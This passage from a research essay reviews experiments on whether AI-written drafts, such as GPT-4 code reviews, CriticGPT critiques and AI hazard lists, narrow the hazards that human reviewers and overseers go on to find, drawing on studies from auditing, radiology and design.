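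Auditors who rated the fraud risk higher were more inclined to consult specialists, though their plans were no better. A checklist that lowers the rating could therefore also make auditors less likely to consult one. The lower ratings resemble the result of the second fault-tree study, where people with an incomplete tree thought failure less likely. But Asare and Wright did not count omitted risks, and the checklist may have lowered the ratings for another reason, which is that a company with two alarming signs of fraud can look fairly safe when most of the other boxes on the form are empty.

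Checklists have clearer benefits in software projects. In *The influence of checklists and roles on software practitioner risk perception*, Keil, Li and colleagues (2008) found that managers who used a checklist identified more risks, but the number they identified had no significant relation to what they then decided. We can infer little from the higher count about whether managers notice hazards the checklist omits, since the count can include the checklist's own items.

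Lists can also affect decisions by directing attention. *Attention-shaping tools, expertise, and perceived control in IT project risk assessment* (2007) describes a role-playing experiment with 118 IT project experts and 140 novices. Attention-shaping tools changed both how risky participants thought a project was and whether they chose to continue it. This is useful when a tool highlights the most serious risks, but an AI's draft would also influence people when it highlights the wrong ones.

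In an experiment by Yu, McIntosh and colleagues (2024), 48 people assessed the risk of code changes and reviewed them. Participants with a risk assessment tool were more aware of which changes were risky and reviewed the code more effectively. They also tended to find the known defects faster, though this difference was not statistically significant. The tool may have helped because a warning that code is risky still leaves the reviewer to find out what is wrong with it, while a finished list of defects leaves less to look for.

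Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested whether pointing out one bug to code reviewers affects which other bugs they find. They had 85 software developers review one of two pieces of code, each with three bugs, two of the same type and one of a different type. Some developers saw a comment from an earlier reviewer that pointed out one of the two matching bugs. The researchers expected the comment to help developers find the other matching bug but distract them from the unrelated one.

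In the first piece of code, the comment was about a bug that reviewers rarely look for. A function crashes if it receives an empty value, but reviewers tend to assume the rest of the program will never send it one. Only 2 of the 17 developers who worked without the comment found the other bug of this type, compared with 13 of the 21 who saw the comment. Some of those who missed it said they had concentrated on the program's logic or did not normally check for such values. They knew enough to find the bug, and one comment was enough to get many of the developers who saw it to use that knowledge.

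However, 14 of the 21 developers with the comment (67%) found the unrelated bug, compared with 14 of the 17 without it (82%). Spadini and colleagues note that this difference is not statistically significant and conclude that comments act as helpful reminders and don't distract. But the groups were too small to rule out a real loss. The odds of finding the unrelated bug were 0.43 times as high with the comment, with a confidence interval from 0.09 to 2.00, so the true effect could be anything from a 91% reduction in the odds to a doubling.

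Taking the two bugs together, the comment widened what developers found. Those who saw it found 64% of the bugs it didn't mention, compared with 47% for those who didn't see it. On average, letting someone read the comment first would have produced a longer list than merging the comment with that person's independent findings. This supports Spadini and colleagues' suggestion that visible comments can work better than separate reviews, at least for a bug that people rarely consider.

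That advantage depends on how many of the omissions match the comment. The comment raised the chance of finding the matching bug by 50 percentage points and lowered the chance of finding the unrelated one by 16. If the 16-point drop is real, a comment like this does more harm than good when there are more than about three unrelated omissions for every matching one. An AI's draft could easily leave out that many unrelated hazards, especially if it covers one type of attack in detail and ignores how the company's own staff might fail.

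The result for the second piece of code probably applies better to an ordinary AI draft, because its comment was about a type of bug that reviewers normally look for. The comment made no detectable difference to whether developers found either bug (22 saw it and 25 did not). Reminding people to check something they would have checked anyway seems to have little effect in either direction. One comment is much shorter than a threat model with ten entries, so the result may not hold for longer drafts.

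Spadini and colleagues also gave the developers a psychological test in which words containing the letter T flashed on a screen. The developers then judged whether more English words contain T or some other letter, and about 70% showed a bias towards the letter they had just seen. The same people showed no clear sign of distraction when they reviewed code, which suggests that a bias in a quick laboratory task may not carry over to professional work.

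### Four mechanisms that could cause narrowing

Smith's explanation of fixation is based on part-list cueing, a memory effect in which seeing some words from a learned list makes the others harder to recall. Slamecka demonstrated it in 1968. One explanation is that the visible words disrupt the order in which a person would otherwise recall the list. In many later experiments, people could recall the forgotten words once the visible ones were taken away.

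If part-list cueing causes narrowing, reviewers will fail to think of hazards they already know, no matter how sceptical they are of the draft or how long they spend on it. They should remember those hazards after they put the draft away. Part-list cueing can't explain why people miss a hazard they would have to work out from the system itself, such as the cables at Browns Ferry.

In radiology, early stopping is called satisfaction of search. In 1990 Berbaum and colleagues added artificial nodules to chest X-rays and found that radiologists then missed more of the real abnormalities in the same images. A draft threat model gives reviewers a set of hazards at the start, so they may feel that the job is nearly done. If so, we would expect them to finish sooner and miss more hazards of every kind. Later studies found that radiologists often keep searching after the first find, so early stopping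 may not fully explain the missed abnormalities even in radiology.

*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* describes five studies in which a list's categories anchored people's estimates. People asked to divide 100% among categories seem to start with equal shares, about 14% each for seven categories or 25% for four, and then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was smaller in people who knew more about the subject, but it still affected leading experts in decision analysis. An overseer might similarly give a draft's five headings roughly equal attention, even if one deserves most of the effort. If the headings also guide the search for new hazards, reviewers will add examples under the existing headings and rarely create a new one.

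The fourth mechanism is that checking a draft takes time the reviewer could have spent searching. *Auditors' memory of internal control information* (Kopp and Bierstaker, 2006) compared auditors who completed a questionnaire about a company's controls with auditors who reviewed one that somebody else had completed. Those who completed it themselves remembered significantly more about both the strengths and the weaknesses of the controls, and their risk ratings were comparable to those of managers at the same firm. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) found that developers with an AI-written review tended to focus on the places it pointed to. If this mechanism is at work, a review will take about as long as before but deal mostly with the draft's entries.

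| Mechanism | Omitted hazards most at risk | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Part-list cueing | Ones the reviewer already knows | They come to mind once the draft is out of sight |
| Early stopping | Any that the reviewer has not yet reached | The review is shorter |
| Anchoring on categories | Ones outside the draft's headings | New entries fall under old headings |
| Checking instead of searching | Ones that take a fresh look at the system to find | Most of the time goes on the draft's entries |

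Starting from equal shares cannot be the only reason people in the fault-tree study gave "all other problems" too little probability. With four categories, people who started at 25% and adjusted too little towards 46.8% would have ended up between the two. The lay people gave 14.0% and the mechanics 21.5%, both below 25%. But the 46.8% may itself be too high. It is the sum of four of the seven categories on the full tree, and equal shares would give those four 57% between them. People with the full tree may also have started from equal shares and adjusted too little, giving those four too much. That would make the other group's shortfall look larger than it was.

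Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three other explanations. People might fail to think of the missing causes, count them under a branch still on the tree, or assume that whoever drew the tree would have included anything important. To separate these, Russo and Kolzow observed which causes people came up with and how they categorized them, and varied how credible the story behind the tree was.

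Failure to think of the missing causes was a broad problem, and unclear categories made it worse. The tree's credibility explained none of the shortfall, even though people had definite ideas about what a credible tree should look like. If the same is true of AI drafts, telling reviewers to distrust them will not be enough to reveal the gaps. However, a cover story about a fault tree is a poor substitute for a fluent document from a system that people use every day, so automation bias could still add to the problem.

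Unclear categories are a danger in threat models too. If a draft has an entry called "monitoring failure", a reviewer who realises that nobody watches the alerts at night may decide that the entry already covers this and not write it down. The people who use the threat model may then test only whether the monitoring software works.

Russo and Kolzow found that people fail to think of missing causes, but this doesn't prove that part-list cueing is responsible, because people may find it just as hard to think of those causes without a list. Bierstaker and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that memory is the main problem. Auditors without a flowchart presumably had to rely more on what they remembered about controls, so if memory were the main problem, the client's matrix should have hurt them at least as much as the others. Instead, it measurably hurt only the auditors who had a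 flowchart to search, as one would expect if they checked the matrix's entries when they could have been looking for gaps in the process. This evidence is indirect, because the auditors without a flowchart may have found so few missing controls that the matrix could hardly reduce the number further.

Early stopping does not explain the results of the code-review experiment well. The comment pointed out one bug, so if developers tended to stop searching after a first find, those who saw the comment should have been less likely to find either of the remaining bugs. Instead, many more of them found the matching bug in the first piece of code, and the comment had no detectable effect in the second.

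The comment about the rarely checked bug fits a category effect better, because it led people to look for more bugs of the same kind. A category effect would also make people worse at finding other kinds of bugs, but the drop from 82% to 67% for the unrelated bug is only weak evidence of that.

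## Do people search less widely after reading an AI's list?

Spadini and colleagues showed developers a comment that pointed out a single bug. Tufano and colleagues later gave developers a whole review by GPT-4, which already named many of the faults in the code. Developers who started from it found no more of the faults than developers who worked alone. Similarly, in other experiments, people copied an example more when they used an image generator, and mammogram readers missed more cancers when software had left them unmarked. Reading an AI's output first probably narrows the search, but we can't tell from the GPT-4 experiment by how much, and nobody appears to have repeated it with a recent model.

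### Code reviewers who started from GPT-4's review

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano and colleagues planted 48 faults in small programs such as a stopwatch and a to-do list, and 29 developers wrote 72 reviews of the programs. For a third of the reviews, the developers had only the code. For another third, they started from GPT-4's review and could delete its comments, reword them or add their own. For the rest, they started from a review that named every planted fault. To see how people would treat a far better tool than any that existed, the researchers wrote this review themselves, used ChatGPT to reword it, and told the developers it was generated automatically.

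| Average per review, unless stated | Working alone | Starting from GPT-4's review | Starting from the complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the supplied review | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that the developer kept | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues that the developer added | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Planted faults in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
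| Different lines of code with a comment, whole group | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes taken | 42 | 56 | 57 |

GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted faults on average, and developers who started from those reviews finished with a median of 50%. If they kept everything GPT-4 had got right, they added about 8 percentage points, or 14% of the faults GPT-4 had missed. Tufano and colleagues conclude that the AI's review biased the developers, who then barely looked for anything else.

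That may be right, but the same numbers could arise without any narrowing. Developers working alone found about half the faults. If they were as likely to find the faults GPT-4 missed as the ones it caught, a developer who searched equally well with the draft would find half of the missing 58% and finish with 71%, so a result of 50% would be a large loss. But if people and GPT-4 mostly notice the same easy faults, the half that developers find alone would include nearly all of GPT-4's 42% and only about 8 percentage points from the faults it missed. Developers who searched equally well with the draft would then also finish with about 50%, so that result would mean the draft did no harm.

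Telling these two possibilities apart would require knowing how often developers working alone found the faults that GPT-4 had missed, but the published results give only the totals. The truth probably lies between the two, since some overlap is almost certain but complete overlap would be surprising.

The experiment was also small, with 24 reviews in each condition. Given the paper's standard error, the odds of finding a planted fault with GPT-4's review could be anywhere from half to twice the odds without it.

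The number of added issues has a similar problem. Developers who saw GPT-4's review reported 11.8 issues, of which they kept 7.1 from the review and added 4.7 of their own. Developers working alone reported 7.7, but some of those must be issues that GPT-4's review also listed, so the 39% gap between 4.7 and 7.7 overstates the fall. If the overlap was 3 issues per review, the difference disappears.

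The complete review allows a fairer comparison because it contained only the planted faults. Developers working alone found about half of the four faults planted in the average program, so roughly 2 of their 7.7 issues were planted and 5.7 were not. Developers with the complete review added 5.6 issues that were not planted. This comparison is rough because it treats a median as an average, but it doesn't suggest that a short, accurate list made people find fewer other problems. GPT-4's list was twice as long and mostly covered less serious issues, so it may have affected people differently.

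The best evidence that developers searched in fewer places comes from the lines of code their reviews covered. Each review covered about as many lines in every condition, but the group that started from GPT-4's reviews covered 23% fewer different lines in total than the group working alone, because their reviews overlapped more. Part of this overlap comes from the study's design, since everyone who reviewed a program with GPT-4's help received the same review and kept most of its comments. The comments they added themselves could still have been as varied as those of developers working alone, but one example from Tufano and colleagues suggests otherwise. Three developers who reviewed a number converter alone raised eight issues in places that neither of the others had marked, while three who started from GPT-4's review raised only three. The researchers chose this single program as an illustration,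 so it is weak evidence.

The extra length of the AI-assisted reviews came mostly from minor points. Two outside developers rated the issues from 1 (optional to fix) to 3 (serious enough to block the code). The planted faults averaged 2.2, other issues found by developers working alone averaged 1.8, and other issues raised by GPT-4 averaged 1.6. In one case, GPT-4 suggested adding comments to code that was already fairly clear. It also missed that a function for hexadecimal numbers used base 8 instead of base 16.

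The timings are evidence against early stopping, which should make reviews shorter. Reviews that started from a draft took about 15 minutes longer on average, though the difference was not statistically significant. Developers with the complete review spent 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 for those working alone. That left them around 40 minutes for everything else, rather than 30, so they had enough time to search. They may have spent much of that time checking the supplied comments against the code.

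Developers also rated their confidence about the same in all three conditions, between 3.5 and 3.8 out of 5. So an overseer who misses something because of a draft may feel just as sure of the result. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after the person has finished, but they did not test this.

### Sketching with an image generator

Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with pictures in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*. They gave 60 people with some visual design experience 20 minutes to sketch as many different chatbot avatars as they could. Everyone saw an example avatar with 14 distinctive features. Twenty people then worked without help, 20 could use Google's image search, and 20 could use Midjourney, which makes pictures from written descriptions. The researchers measured fixation on the example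 by counting how many of the 14 features appeared in each sketch.

In the researchers' statistical model, a typical sketch has about 3.3 copied features without help, 4.6 with image search and 4.9 with Midjourney. This is good evidence that Midjourney increased copying, but poor evidence that it did so more than an ordinary image search, because the difference between those two groups is small compared with the uncertainty in each estimate.

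The paper also reports fewer and less varied ideas with AI, but this evidence is weaker. The best estimates are 19% fewer sketches, with a plausible range from 48% fewer to 30% more, and 25% less variety, with a range from 52% less to 19% more. People using AI also spent some of the 20 minutes writing prompts. When the researchers adjusted for the time each person spent sketching, the fall in the number of sketches disappeared.

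The copied features came from the researchers' example, which people had seen before they used Midjourney. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues think people became fixated partly while writing their prompts and partly while responding to the pictures that came back. Some went from copying the example to copying the AI's pictures. Something similar could happen to an overseer who reads a threat model and then asks an AI for more hazards. If the request describes the existing list, the AI may well suggest similar hazards.

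*The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* reports the opposite result. In a laboratory experiment, generative AI made design students and students of other subjects more creative when they were coming up with ideas, which the researchers attribute to less fixation. Professional designers using a newer model also benefited in a field experiment. But the researchers scored how novel, relevant and complex the designs were, whereas Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues counted features copied from an example. Sio and colleagues found that examples can make ideas more novel while narrowing their range, so the two results may not conflict.

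### Cancers that the software did not mark

Researchers can test for missed items more directly with mammograms, because they know which images contain a cancer. Clinics have used software that marks suspicious areas for a human reader to check. Earlier evaluations found that one program, R2 ImageChecker, marked around 90% of cancers but also averaged about two marks per case. A reader used to seeing so many marks could easily take an unmarked image as a sign that there is no cancer.

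Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, chose 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer. The software had failed on 20 of the cancers, putting no mark on nine and marking only the wrong places on eleven. Twenty readers judged the cases with the software's marks and did much worse than the researchers expected. To check whether the cases were simply hard, the researchers gave them to 19 other readers without the marks.

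| Cancers | Correct decisions with the software | Correct decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked in the right place (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| No mark (9) | 21% | 46% |

A correct decision means calling the woman back for further tests. Six of the cancers were probably impossible to see on the films. Excluding them, the figures are 33% and 54% for unmarked cancers, and 55% and 67% for wrongly marked ones.

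The gap is large, but the missing marks may not explain all of it. The two groups had different readers, who were not randomly assigned because the researchers planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Readers with the software also did somewhat worse on cancers it had marked correctly and were right slightly more often about healthy women, so they may have been more reluctant to call anyone back.

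Taplin and colleagues avoided this problem by having the same 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without software, six months apart. *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer*, in Patient Care Online, reports that the radiologists found 37.4% of the cancers the software didn't mark when reading without it and 30.1% when reading with it. This drop of about a fifth is a much better estimate than the one from the two separate groups. The radiologists found almost the same share of marked cancers either way (82.7% without the software and 83.1% with it).

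Taplin's radiologists found 63.2% of the cancers that appeared within a year without the software and 62% with it, so the overall figure hardly shows the loss. NEJM Clinician describes an analysis of 1.6 million mammograms at 90 centres, in which the share of cancers found did not change at those that adopted such software. In AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers*, Alberdi describes a similar pattern in an earlier trial. The average effect was zero, but there were gains and losses that depended on the reader's skill and the difficulty of the case. Counting only the hazards in finished threat models could hide a loss in the same way.

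Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways in which a missing mark could cause a missed cancer. Readers may look less carefully at an unmarked image, or they may see the abnormality, notice that the software hasn't marked it, and decide that it is harmless. The second would be a fifth cause of narrowing, in addition to the four in the previous section. An overseer may think of a hazard, see that the draft doesn't mention it, and conclude that it can't be serious. A list of the overseer's final additions would not show that they had considered it.

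Such deference can be reasonable when a tool is usually right, but it becomes dangerous when the tool gets worse and nobody notices. Only ten readers, half of those who used the software, returned the questionnaire. Four of them thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the earlier trial, when the proportion had risen from about 30% to two-thirds. Five thought the marks were more useful than before, because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones.

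Russo and Kolzow found that the credibility of a fault tree did not explain why people overlooked its missing branches. The mammogram readers had used the software before, which may be why they relied on it more. They also knew to look at the films before the marks, so an unrecorded first look did not prevent the loss.

These results only partly apply to threat models. A mammogram reader judges one image at a time and can see all of it, while an overseer has to imagine how a system could cause harm. The test cases also contained far more cancers and software failures than a clinic would normally see.

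### Do newer models change the picture?

GPT-4's 42% is out of date for some kinds of code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 changes to open-source software, each with a bug that people later confirmed. The best system, which used Claude Opus 5, named the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time, up from 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 five months earlier. Scores fell sharply on one company's private code, where finding a bug more often depended on knowing the rest of the project.

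AI reviewers did less well in other tests. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), the best systems caught about a third of known defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist made useful comments 78.0% of the time but caught only 8.1% of the defects. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) reports that AI reviewers still comment too much on style and too little on correctness and security, much as GPT-4 did.

When the draft is better, the same degree of narrowing causes reviewers to miss fewer faults. If the draft contains 42% of the faults, a reviewer who finds half of the rest ends up with 71% of the total, and one who finds only 14% of the rest ends up with 50%. If the draft contains 71.9%, the same two reviewers end up with about 86% and 76%. The loss from narrowing therefore falls from 21 percentage points to 10.

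However, a strong model misses some kinds of fault more than others. Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers did worst on large, mixed changes and on bugs that require reasoning about distant parts of the code. Hazards like the shared cable route at Browns Ferry are of this kind, and people also find them hard to spot. Reviewers may also trust a better model more, so they might look less hard for what it has missed.

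None of these tests included human reviewers, so they show how drafts have changed but not whether people now read them differently. Yang and colleagues still cite the 2024 experiment when discussing how AI reviews affect people. The complete review in that experiment is therefore the closest we have to a test of an excellent draft. Developers who received it kept nearly all of it and took no less time than the others, but they had less experience with good AI reviews than developers have now.

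*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), an eye-tracking experiment, gives some idea of how people look at work they believe an AI wrote. The researchers gave 32 software practitioners four short files to review. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. The same passages carried the label for some participants and not for others.

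Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, by about 15 seconds (60%) for one 25-line passage. The researchers also measured how far the eyes jumped between pauses, since short jumps suggest close, line-by-line reading. The label did not affect the length of the jumps, although many participants said they read AI-generated code more thoroughly.

This counts against the simplest form of automation bias, in which people only glance at what the machine has produced. But it doesn't test narrowing, because the label was on the code under review, whereas a draft threat model is a list of problems in something else. The researchers also didn't measure whether anyone found the faults they had put in the files. People who looked longer at the labelled passages could even have had less attention left for the rest, much as checking a draft can replace searching.

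Each label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used this prompt in their review. Seven of them, including two who also used it as background information, treated it as a specification and checked the code against it. An overseer who receives a draft threat model with its prompt could do the same, but that check would not reveal any hazard the prompt left out.

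### Judging the listed threats

An overseer also has to decide whether the listed hazards are real. Mbaka and Tuma (2024) studied this with security threats in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*. They published the plan for an experiment with practitioners and a pilot on 41 master's students. Each student judged 20 threats to two software systems. Half the threats were real and half were made up. Students had either advice from GPT-3.5, a diagram of how data flows through the system, both, or neither.

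| Help available | Real threats accepted, out of 10 | Made-up threats accepted, out of 10 | Correct judgements, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| AI advice | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Diagram and AI advice | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

Students with AI advice accepted more of the real threats but also more of the made-up ones, and on the whole were no better at telling the two apart. Students with both kinds of help were right about as often as they would have been by guessing. Every student with access to the AI took its first answer. Most of them knew little about security, so experienced practitioners might have been more critical. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a current one would probably give better advice.

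Better advice would raise these scores even if people still accepted whatever the model told them. The scores also don't measure whether the students could think of threats missing from the list, because they had no chance to add any. The pilot is therefore evidence about whether people accept false entries, as when developers keep a poor comment from GPT-4's review, and not about whether the list narrows their search.

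A search found no published results from the planned experiment with practitioners. Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, had 98 students judge real and made-up threats, but that experiment was about diagrams. Researchers could adapt the pilot's materials to test narrowing by leaving five of the ten real threats off the list, then comparing how many of the omitted threats people name with the shortened list and with no list.

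## When does AI help people find more hazards?

In several experiments, people with an AI's help listed more risks or faults than people without it, and at least some of the extra entries were useful. In the study closest to hazard analysis, teams asked an AI for ideas when they ran out of their own, which is very different from starting with a finished draft. None of the experiments measured how many hazards the AI had omitted were found by people, so they don't rule out narrowing. AI help can also improve each person's list while making different people's lists more alike, a drawback that appears only when the lists are compared.

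### Teams that asked for help when they were stuck

*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) reports on ten workshops in which 54 people listed the benefits and risks of an AI system and ways to reduce the risks. Six teams considered a chatbot companion for emotional support, and four considered a system that monitors kidney patients and helps allocate transplants. Half of the teams had an AI assistant, built on GPT-4.1, next to their online whiteboard. When asked, it could suggest a risk, group similar ideas, look up real incidents, or give a hint of three to five words about something missing from the board.

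| | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, no AI | Kidney system, with AI | Kidney system, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Mitigations | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| Total | 242 | 163 | 138 | 98 |
| People | 15 | 14 | 14 | 11 |

Teams with the AI listed 20% more risks for the chatbot and 10% more for the kidney system. Most of the 119 extra items were benefits or mitigations, and only 20 were risks.

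The paper reports that AI teams produced 48% more items for the chatbot and 22% more for the kidney system. The 48% matches the paper's totals, but the kidney system's totals of 138 and 98 give an increase of 41%. The 22% may be a mistake, since it is the increase in benefits alone (33 compared with 27). The 10% increase in risks matters more to an overseer than the increase in total items.

Even that 10% may only reflect team size. The kidney teams with AI had three more people between them, and they listed fewer risks per person (3.3, compared with 3.8 without AI). For the chatbot, the AI teams still listed more risks per person (6.4, compared with 5.7). Counting per person is a little unfair to larger teams, because people in a group have to wait their turn to speak. Each condition also had only two or three teams, so one unusually productive team could account for differences of this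 size in either direction.

There is better evidence that AI improved the quality of the chatbot risks. Raters who worked in law or AI engineering and knew little about how any particular team had worked gave the AI teams' risks higher scores for plausibility (3.86 versus 3.56 out of 5) and severity (3.56 versus 3.30). For the kidney system, the AI teams' risks were more specific to that system but no more plausible or severe. Govers and colleagues did not require the raters to have medical knowledge, so the raters may have failed to recognise some good medical risks.

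Govers and colleagues suggest that the AI helped less with the kidney system because people need to know a subject to build on an AI's suggestions. If so, overseers reviewing a familiar kind of system should benefit more than these teams did. They may benefit less when a hazard depends on information the model lacks, such as how a company's night shift handles alerts.

How the teams used the AI probably matters as much as the numbers. They mostly turned to it when they were out of ideas or short of time, and one participant recalled that nobody on the team wanted to use it until they had thought of their own ideas. Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI. The workshops therefore show that an AI can help people who have already done some thinking. No team started from a finished, AI-written list, so the workshops don't show what effect that would have had.

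The assistant was also hinting at gaps in a list that people had written, whereas an overseer with an AI's draft has to find the gaps that the AI left. Gaps in the people's list may be much easier to fill, because the AI doesn't have to overcome the team's fixation.

An earlier version of the assistant was more like a drafted threat model, because it posted its own ideas every five to seven minutes without being asked. People in the design workshops found this intrusive, and one called it "patronising", so Govers and colleagues changed it to respond only on request. They conclude that an AI works better when people ask for its ideas than when it volunteers them, but the ten workshops tested only the final version, comparing it with having no AI. The complaints don't show whether the interruptions led people to find fewer risks.

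It is also unclear whether the AI made people better at thinking of risks themselves. Across both systems, teams with the AI listed 142 risks and teams without it listed 122. If a quarter of the 142 came directly from the AI, people on those teams wrote about 107 themselves, fewer than the teams without it. The true share for risks could be much lower than a quarter, and people may have left out risks that the AI had already added. Still, the longer lists are compatible with modest narrowing.

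The researchers noticed that the risks people identified were more often systemic and long-term, while the AI's were mostly about what the model could or couldn't do. This is a good reason to use both. It also suggests that an AI's draft would omit systemic and long-term hazards, and that people would find fewer of them if reading the draft made them think more like the AI.

After the workshops, people whose teams had assessed the chatbot with AI felt less anxious and more confident about assessing risks than people whose teams had assessed it without AI. They were also more comfortable recommending the chatbot to a friend or relative (2.74 compared with 1.97 out of 5), even though they had listed more risks for it. Govers and colleagues treat these differences as a benefit. The teams' greater confidence may be justified, since they also listed more mitigations, but a long list and a helpful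 assistant could also reassure overseers too much. One participant said that, under time pressure, team members became "less critical of what the tool said".

### What people find after the tool is gone

An AI's list can also teach people a better way to search for hazards. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested this with *Farsight*, a tool for people who build applications by prompting a language model. Farsight uses a language model to suggest, from the developer's prompt, how people might use the application, whom each use could affect, and how it could harm them. It arranges the suggestions in a tree, and the developer can edit them, delete them or add more.

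The experiment had 42 participants from Google, half of them software engineers. They first spent ten minutes listing the possible harms of an email summariser without help. They then worked on a system for detecting toxic text, using either Farsight, a simpler version called Farsight Lite, or a written guide to thinking about harms. Finally, they spent another ten minutes listing the possible harms of an article summariser, again without help.

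| Aid used in the middle task | People | Average change in harms listed without help |
|---|---|---|
| Farsight | 14 | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | 14 | +3.00 |
| Written guide | 14 | −0.14 |

The increases for both versions of Farsight were statistically significant, and the average likelihood and severity of the harms stayed about the same. Nobody had access to the AI in the last task, so it can't have written the extra harms. This makes the result better evidence that participants searched better than a count of harms from a list the AI helped to write. Participants also listed about four more harms while using either version than while using the guide, but those lists included AI-written harms that the participants had chosen to keep.

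The participants' descriptions of their work suggest why they improved. At first, most asked how the technology could fail. After using any of the three aids, more of them began with a particular use and the people it might affect. With Farsight especially, they also thought more about people who never use the application and about harms that lead to other harms. One Farsight user saw separate suggestions that moderators might use the toxicity detector and that hate groups might use it to find recruits. The participant combined these into a harm the AI had not listed, that moderators could receive death threats from such groups.

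This is the opposite of fixation, and it resembles the code-review experiment in which a comment about a rarely checked bug helped developers find another of the same type. In both cases people seem to have learned about a kind of problem they had been neglecting. Farsight's users had more to learn than most overseers would, since they rated their experience of responsible AI at 2.55 out of 5 on average, and many had never tried to list an AI system's harms before.

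Part of the difference between the groups may come from the written guide tiring people out. Three people found fewer harms after using it, and Wang and colleagues suspect fatigue was the reason. They also describe the full version of Farsight as more effective than Farsight Lite on every measure, although the gain in harms found without help was larger with Lite (3.00) than with the full version (2.42). With 14 people in each group, that difference means little, but it gives no reason to think that the longer, interactive tree taught people more.

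A larger problem for the question of narrowing is that people used what they had learned to assess a different application. An overseer usually has to find the hazards missing from a draft in the same system the draft describes, often with the draft still open. Somebody could learn a good method from Farsight's list of harms for the toxicity detector and still overlook the harms missing from it.

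The new method might make some hazards harder to find. A person who starts with users and the people around them may spend less time on how the system stores its data, for example. Wang and colleagues ask whether language models could lead people to overlook other types of harm. The total number of harms found can't show whether this happens, because it can rise while one type disappears.

### AI critiques of summaries and code

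In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) studied whether AI-written criticism helps people judge an AI's work. They asked people to find as many faults as they could in summaries of long texts. Some worked alone, and others saw eight critiques by a language model, which they could accept with a click and then edit. Those with the critiques reported about 50% more faults.

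Some summaries contained a flaw that their writers had deliberately made hard to detect. People found it 45% of the time with the AI's critiques and 27% of the time without them. The writers judged about the same share of the reported faults to be valid in both conditions (71% and 73%), so the AI did not simply persuade people to accept bad criticism. People also rated the model's own summaries more strictly with the critiques, giving them an average of 4.9 out of 7 rather than 5.6. This is encouraging for oversight, because a good list of faults should lower people's ratings.

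However, most of the faults on the aided lists came from the AI's critiques. Aided people accepted about as many faults from the AI as unaided people found. Since the aided lists were about 50% longer, aided people must have added roughly half as many faults of their own as unaided people found. As in the GPT-4 code-review experiment, this could be because the AI's critiques narrowed their search or because the critiques already included faults they would have found themselves.

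People with AI help also found more faults that were both valid and novel (0.24 per summary, compared with 0.18), but the standard errors are 0.06 and 0.05, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Saunders and colleagues published the data needed to measure narrowing, including the critiques each person saw, the faults each person reported and the flaws the writers had planted. A researcher could select the planted flaws that none of the AI's eight critiques mentioned and compare how often people with and without the critiques found them. The comparison would be fair because, for each summary, one person worked with the critiques and another without them. The model is old and the task is not hazard analysis, but this check would address the question more directly than any of the published averages.

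In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out bugs in code, and compared it with the paid contractors who reviewed code for OpenAI. The contractors typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs planted for the test than the contractors did. The people who planted the bugs had to check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts, so the bugs were not chosen to be easy for AI to find.

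Other contractors started with CriticGPT's comments in the review form. Their reviews were much more comprehensive than those by people working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They often deleted its comments and less often added new ones. As a result, their reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, though more than reviews by people working alone.

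So the contractors mainly filtered the AI's comments. Filtering is useful when an AI's draft contains many false entries, but an overseer also needs to add hazards the draft missed. The contractors may have added little because the AI was so much better at finding these bugs. They may also have searched less because the form was already filled in. McAleese and colleagues' experiment can't separate these explanations, because it had no condition in which people reviewed the code first and somebody then merged their comments with CriticGPT's.

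AI criticism also helped people find problems in answers that others had rated flawless. OpenAI took ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless" and asked CriticGPT to find problems in them. When it identified one, another contractor reviewed the answer along with the criticism, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When contractors re-rated flawless answers without criticism, 6% received similarly poor ratings. The gap probably overstates the effect of the criticism, because the 24% figure covers only answers in which CriticGPT had identified a problem.

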